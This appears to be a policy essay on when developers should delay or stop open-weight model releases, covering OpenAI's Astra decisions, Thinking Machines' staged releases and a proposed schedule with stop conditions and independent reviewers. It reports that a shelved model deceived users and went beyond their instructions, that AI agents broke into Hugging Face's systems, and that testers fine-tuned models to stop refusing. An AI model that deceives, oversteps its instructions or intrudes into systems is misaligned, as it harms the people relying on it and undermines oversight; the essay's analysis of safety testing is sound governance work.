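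*Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports that xAI still had not released the model about a year after the original promise. The page only summarises a Reddit discussion, which is weak evidence, but no sign of a release has turned up elsewhere, so the model is best recorded as unreleased as of summer 2026. xAI does not appear to have blamed the delay on a safety test.

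xAI seems to have faced little beyond online complaints for missing the date it had announced for opening Grok 3. If the harm from a broken promise is 2 instead of 40, the threshold in the first example is 1.2%, almost the same as with no announcement. But the Grok 3 promise was easy to break, because Musk had given only an approximate date and the model was already a year old by then, so few businesses can have been waiting for it. Moonshot, by contrast, had named a particular day for K3, and made its promise while it was turning away subscribers.

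The size of *A* therefore depends on who has made plans around the date. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in 2025 without obvious lasting damage, and Mistral missed a reported date by two days with hardly any reaction. A developer that says it can't delay because it has announced a date may be overestimating the damage a delay would do.

### The closed models OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI twice changed its plans for a hosted model in 2026 because of what its tests found. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It said it would expand testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, and an official described the delay as voluntary.

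OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met this threshold, which is the right approach when a mistake could cause serious harm.

Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 more recent flaws. While working on that set, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page.

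OpenAI released Astra anyway on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It began with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In the terms used for weight releases, OpenAI delayed and modified the release but never meant to halt it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported on August 10 that OpenAI would eventually release the model.

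OpenAI could rely on these measures only because it was hosting the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement would have meant little if people could download the weights. If OpenAI had promised to release Astra's weights, the same finding would have forced it to choose between a long delay, removing the capability, and stopping the release.

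The second case went further. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

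OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, but the planned October date does not appear to have been public. Most people learned of the plan when the Wall Street Journal reported its cancellation, so OpenAI had little public promise to break. It also had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Meta was in a similar position when it held back one size of Llama 2.

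Closed models are a fair comparison in some respects, because their developers also face impatient customers and fast competitors. A delay can cost them more, since a company earns nothing from a hosted model it hasn't launched, whereas Moonshot was already selling access to K3 and could have continued while keeping the weights private. In August, OpenAI accepted a two-week pause in some training and what its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as "great cost and delays to frontier research", though partly because its AI agents had earlier broken into Hugging Face's systems.

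In other respects the comparison is too favorable to open-weight developers. OpenAI could solve part of its problem with safeguards and widen access gradually, and no partner had a copy it might publish first. OpenAI would also have suffered more from a mistake than an open-weight developer would. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived customers or exceeded their instructions, it would have happened in OpenAI's products, and customers would have blamed OpenAI. The harm from a downloaded model is more likely to fall on people with no connection to the developer, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. So a closed developer probably counts a larger share of *H*.

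Competition can also make a closed developer less willing to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. An open-weight developer can make the same argument about a competitor's release, but it is a good argument only if the competitor would publish something as dangerous at about the same time.

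OpenAI's two decisions show that test results can change a company's plans even when a lot of money is at stake. They are much weaker evidence that test results would change the plans of a company that has publicly promised to give up control of its model on a particular day.

### The case for announcing a date

A developer could avoid breaking a promise by publishing the weights without announcing a date. It would still have an internal launch date that partners and staff were working towards, which can put much of the same pressure on testers. The complaints about GPT-4o concerned a date that OpenAI's own managers had chosen. Keeping the date secret also gives people outside the company no time to prepare.

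Announcing a release in advance gives outsiders time to test the model and object. After Connor Leahy announced his in 2019, a critic persuaded him not to release his model. Moonshot's preview of K3 gave the British and American institutes time to test it before the weights came out. If Moonshot had published the weights on the first day, the same assessment would have come a week after the release.

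Much of this benefit comes from access to the model, and an announced date is of little use to testers without it. But a government laboratory with several models waiting can use the date to prioritize the one whose weights are about to become public, and run its quickest relevant tests before the deadline.

Defenders can use the time to fix their systems. OpenAI first limited Astra to businesses so that those businesses could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Advance notice of a weight release can also help them do this, because it tells companies when attackers will be able to use the model without a host watching. The notice helps less if the preview is open to everyone, since attackers can start at the same time as defenders. Moonshot's open preview of K3 therefore gave defenders less of a head start than Astra's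 restricted launch.

Whether an announcement makes a release safer depends on how often the developer acts on what testers find. Suppose again that 100 dangerous models are awaiting release, and that developers' own tests catch 60. With no public date, the developers act on every finding and stop all 60. With an announced date and a preview, outside testers raise the number caught to 80, but the developers ignore some warnings to keep their promises. They would have to act on at least three-quarters of the findings to stop 60 models. If they acted on only half, they would stop 40, and the announcement would have made releases less safe.

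## A release schedule that keeps stopping possible

A developer can keep much of the benefit of an early announcement and avoid much of the harm by inviting outside testers early and waiting until late in the process to announce the release date. Thinking Machines described part of such a plan on July 31, 2026, when it explained how it had decided to publish its first two models.

### Thinking Machines' stages

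Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in steps. A small group gets hosted access first, then the public gets monitored access, and the weights may follow. Hosted fine-tuning, which the company sells through its Tinker service, can be an intermediate step. Early access lets defenders patch their systems and build tools that detect attacks, while vetted safety researchers study the model's internal workings. The developer then learns from monitored public use what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are removed.

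Thinking Machines writes that its release stages are "not a fixed sequence that automatically ends with releasing the model's weights". OpenAI never said this about GPT-2 after it began calling its releases a series. Thinking Machines also expects that it could publish some withheld models once defences improve.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small in three ways. First, its staff measured the models' dangerous knowledge and their ability to apply it, then tried a broad set of harmful requests. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Second, four outside organisations had early access, including Scale AI, which looked for ways to make the models break Thinking Machines' rules. Third, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous capabilities. These versions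 remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

The last test was still unusual in March 2026, when Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines describes a milder test than OpenAI's. It trained the models to stop refusing, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives refusal scores but no scores for the versions trained to stop refusing, so outsiders cannot tell how close those versions came to a dangerous level.

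Thinking Machines admits that its plan is incomplete. It has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what changes should prompt a pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions, but does not appear to have published one by early December. In August it offered grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on open-weight safety (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

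The company has followed its stages unevenly. It published Inkling's weights on July 15, the day it launched the model, so there was no hosted-only stage for the public. It released Inkling-Small's weights on July 30 (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026), fulfilling its promise to do so after testing.

The next model, Inkling 2 Small, did start with hosted access, on November 5. But Thinking Machines said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish the weights "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming". It had chosen a release week before it had all the results, and it made release conditional on finishing the tests without saying what results were needed. On the same day, Artificial Analysis announced in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that the planned release would make Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring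 open-weight model from outside China. If the tests had then found a problem, stopping the release would have meant giving up a ranking that had already been publicized.

The July results could not substitute for new ones. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 13 for Inkling-Small, and 25% on the programming benchmark FrontierCode, compared with 17% for Kimi K3. Thinking Machines had justified the first release partly by pointing out that its models were well short of the frontier, but that argument was weaker for Inkling 2 Small.

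### Matching access to risk

Several researchers have proposed basing a model's openness on its measured risk. Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, a developer can publish the weights of a model in the green zone. A model belongs there only if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or maliciously fine-tuned it. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer can host it or give vetted researchers access while evaluating a weight release.

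*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers prepare a "staged-release playbook". Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use the model without copying the weights. The sandbox seems safer for a popular model, given how quickly LLaMA leaked from its approved recipients.

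Casper and colleagues discuss more technical ways to stop short of a full release. A developer could put part of the model on the user's machine and keep the rest on its own server, so that it could still cut the user off. But attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encryption that lets users run a model without reading its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion. For now, ordinary hosting and hosted fine-tuning are the practical choices. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse before releasing the weights.

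A developer that sorts its models into tiers still has a practical problem if a finding arrives after it has announced a release date. The order in which it tests, decides and announces matters as much here as the tier.

### The schedule

The schedule below puts the announcement near the end. The day counts are illustrative, and the schedule assumes that the developer has separately approved hosted access.

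| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The developer publishes its release criteria, with no date |
| 1 | It freezes the model, records the stop conditions and opens hosted access |
| 1–28 | Its own staff and outside testers test the frozen model with the safeguards removed |
| 28 | Outside testers report |
| 29–34 | A reviewer outside the launch team approves or refuses the release |
| 34 | If the reviewer approves, the developer names the day |
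| 44 | It uploads the weights, unless the reviewer has stopped the release |

Moonshot promised K3's weights by July 27 without saying what could prevent the release. If it had first published its criteria for release, customers would have known that the weights depended on a decision still to come. The criteria should include a fixed ceiling on dangerous capability as well as any comparison with rival models, because a comparison alone lets the baseline keep rising as rival models become more capable.

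The developer freezes the version it plans to publish by recording a digital fingerprint of the file, and the reviewer checks the fingerprint again before the upload. If the developer trains the model further, as Mistral did with Large 4, the fingerprint no longer matches and the relevant tests start again.

The testers get a version of the model without safeguards, so it doesn't refuse requests, and the means to fine-tune it for attacks. The government testers who examined K3 had neither a fine-tuned version nor the weights to make one.

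**Written stop conditions** turn the general criteria into specific test results. One might require a hold if the model, after malicious fine-tuning, completes a simulated attack on a defended network more than once in 20 attempts. Another should require a hold if any compulsory test is unfinished, which would have applied to WizardLM-2. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer can give a dated copy to an outside body. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds for gpt-oss, but METR had no way to check them.

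**Outside testers report on day 28**, before the reviewer decides, so that their work can affect the decision. Orange Cyberdefense, by contrast, planned to run its in-depth tests of Large 4 after the weights were out. A deadline can hurry testers, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a laboratory should not set one for its reviewers at all. Letting the testers extend the deadline is a reasonable compromise. If a trial with human volunteers needs eight weeks, day 28 becomes day 56 and every later step moves too.

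A release should need approval from a person or body that does not work for the launch team or earn a bonus from the launch. One refusal from this reviewer should be enough to stop the release, since a committee like DeepSeek's might let the launch side outvote the safety side. The upload system should also require the reviewer's key, so that nobody can accidentally publish without approval. The board might keep the power to overrule a refusal, but it should have to publish its reasons before the upload.

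**Partners get no usable weights before approval.** Stability AI could not hold back Stable Diffusion 1.5 because Runway had a copy. Hosting companies need time to prepare, but they can set up their servers with a file of random numbers of the same size and shape as the real weights. After approval, the developer can send them the real weights in encrypted form and release the key when it publishes the model.

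**The developer announces the release date last.** By day 34 the reviewer has seen the planned results, so a surprise is less likely. A shorter notice period also gives customers and journalists less time to plan around the date, which should reduce the developer's loss if it breaks its promise. In the earlier calculation, that loss raised the threshold for waiting. The developer should state in the announcement that the reviewer can still stop the release.

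The release can still be stopped after it is approved on day 34, because the approval covers only what people knew that day. Most written policies say little about warnings that arrive later, so the schedule makes the reviewer responsible for handling them until the file is public.

### What clinical trials can lend

Researchers running large medical trials often write down, before enrolling patients, what results would end the trial early. An independent committee looks at the data as they come in, while the researchers usually do not see how each group is doing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends something similar for experiments on how AI affects people. Its thresholds can trigger a review, a pause in enrolment or a halt to data collection, depending on the problem.

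A developer with many stop conditions will get false alarms, so it helps to have several possible responses. If the developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If every alarm meant a permanent halt, it would lose about two in five of its safe models and would probably soon weaken the rules.

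If an alarm pauses the release and prompts a second test with the same error rate, a safe model has about a 2.5% chance of failing at least one condition both times. But the second test can also wrongly clear a dangerous model, so it should be larger than the first. If the two results differ, the weights should stay private until the testers understand why.

The comparison with medicine fails in an important respect, because a developer has to decide before the public has the weights, so most of its evidence comes from simulations. A trial committee, by contrast, sees what happens to real patients and can protect the remaining ones by stopping the trial.

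Enrolling more patients in a drug trial narrows the uncertainty about the drug's effect, but running the same test on a model a thousand times does not show what an attacker could do with better tools next year. A stop condition therefore needs a margin for progress that nobody has measured yet. A weight release should also wait until the reviewer approves it, whereas a medical trial normally continues unless the committee objects.

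### A finding three days before publication

Suppose the model has passed and the company has announced its release for day 44. The company's own testers saw no successes in 20 attempts at the simulated attack on a defended network. On day 41, an outside security company using new software to run the fine-tuned model reports four successes in 20 attempts, more than the one that the stop condition allows.

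Both results may be right. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts about one time in 20, and the new software may work better. But luck is a poor explanation for the four successes, because if the true success rate were 5%, four or more successes in 20 attempts would happen less than 2% of the time.

The security company calls the reviewer on a number that someone answers day and night until the upload. The reviewer withdraws the approval within an hour, before anyone has checked the finding. Withdrawing it with three days left does little harm and prevents an early upload. The reviewer then tells the chief executive, the launch team, the other testers and the hosting partners, whose copies are still locked. The team running the hosted service searches its records for similar attacks, tightens its filters and informs the government testers.

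By the next morning, the reviewer has to decide whether the result, if correct, would meet a stop condition. It would, so the company cancels day 44. Nobody has to prove by then that the model is dangerous, which could take weeks.

On day 42, the company announces that it will not publish on day 44 because an outside test found a possible hacking risk above its limit. It says that the hosted model remains available with tighter controls and that it will report again in two weeks. It leaves out the details of the attack and gives no new date. This is more informative than OpenAI's July 2025 statement that it needed "additional safety tests", which left people guessing whether it had found something.

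To reopen the release, the security company and a second team run the attack 200 times with the new software. A true success rate of 5% would produce about 10 successes and a rate of 20% about 40, so the teams are unlikely to confuse the two. If the rate is within the limit and the teams can explain the first result, the reviewer may approve the release again, and the company releasing the model can set a new date at least ten days ahead.

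If the finding holds up, the company can try to remove the capability, but it then has a new model and goes back to day 1. It can't raise the limit to five successes in 20 and publish the original model. After 90 days it has to say whether it still plans to release the model. Otherwise a delay could become a halt without an announcement, as it did with Meta's 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Three past releases under the schedule

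Kimi K3's release would have changed the most. If day 1 had been the hosted launch on July 16, outside reports would have been due on August 12 and the earliest publication date would have been August 28, a month later than the actual date. The British and American results of July 23 would have arrived early in the testing period, so testers could have followed them up with malicious fine-tuning, biology tests and a closer look at the kernel attacks that Moonshot itself had measured.

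K3 might still have passed, since a sensible ceiling could have been set above its level. But a condition against releasing the weights of any model that completed the 32-step network attack would have applied on July 23, a week after the hosted launch, and the developer could have stopped the release without breaking a promised date.

This schedule probably would not have changed the outcome for gpt-oss, since OpenAI had already tested a maliciously fine-tuned model and had no firm public release date. But its outside reviewers would have had more freedom, because OpenAI could not have excluded improvements that took more than 14 business days. OpenAI would also have repeated the important tests on the final weights instead of relying on a "near-final" version.

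The wording of the stop condition could have affected whether the release went ahead. Zhang reports that on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models were within five points of the estimated expert score. A rule to stop at the expert score could therefore have allowed a release that a rule to stop five points below it would have blocked. If OpenAI had given METR its thresholds beforehand, outsiders would at least know which kind of rule it had chosen.

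Mistral would have had to choose between two versions of Large 4. It could have frozen the preview on October 6 and published it on November 18 at the earliest. Or it could have finished its three weeks of extra training, frozen the result around October 27, and published around December 9. Testers would have known from the preview where to look first, so the second round of tests might have been shorter. Either way, Mistral would have missed its October target. If it had chosen the better model, it would also have lost about six weeks in which it could advertise that model as a new open release.

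### Objections

**Rivals will publish anyway.** In a 2025 example from Özcan and colleagues, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but a developer could easily ask why it should wait when rivals are releasing such capable models.

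If a rival has already published a model that seems equally dangerous, the reviewer should be able to reconsider, but only after testing that model in the same way, and without dropping the fixed ceiling. If the rival is still a month from publishing, holding the release for a month gives defenders an extra month to prepare.

Some customers need a release date so they can buy hardware or schedule staff, and ten days' notice is short for them. The developer can tell them the release criteria and the model's size much earlier, and they can build on the hosted version in the meantime. Thinking Machines let customers fine-tune Inkling 2 Small before its weights were public but didn't let them download the results until the release. This kept the weights private but left customers waiting for their own work. A developer that does this should tell customers at the start that they may never be able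 to download their fine-tuned models, and price the service accordingly.

A customer that can't accept this uncertainty can use an older model whose weights are already available. That is a loss for the developer, and a company short of money may decide it can't afford the schedule.

Companies can bend even precise criteria by choosing easy tests or giving testers poor tools. *Who Can Say No?* accepts that rules only move discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger. It recommends that an independent supervisor keep the raw records, check a sample of decisions, and publish any override or change to the rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the laboratory would keep the records itself and disclose that it does.

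This makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. A developer that controls the reviewer's job can still replace the reviewer, and outsiders may learn of this only after the weights are public. A criterion such as "more than one success in 20 attempts" is also much harder to reinterpret than one about whether society is ready, which Thinking Machines wants to consider but does not yet know how to measure.

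**Long holds concentrate power.** *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep the most capable systems closed but acknowledges what people lose without the weights. Researchers can't audit a model independently, speakers of neglected languages can't adapt it, and everyone depends more on a few providers. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

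A six-week schedule hardly affects this balance, but repeated permanent halts would. The developer would also profit from them, since it could keep selling hosted access to a model that nobody else could run. A company that no longer wanted to release open weights could use a weak safety finding as an excuse to stop.

The reviewer should have to justify a long hold as well as a release. During a hold, the reviewer should publish the reason every 90 days and let outside researchers test the model on the developer's servers. If the reason is no longer valid, the company should either publish the weights or admit that it is keeping them for commercial reasons.
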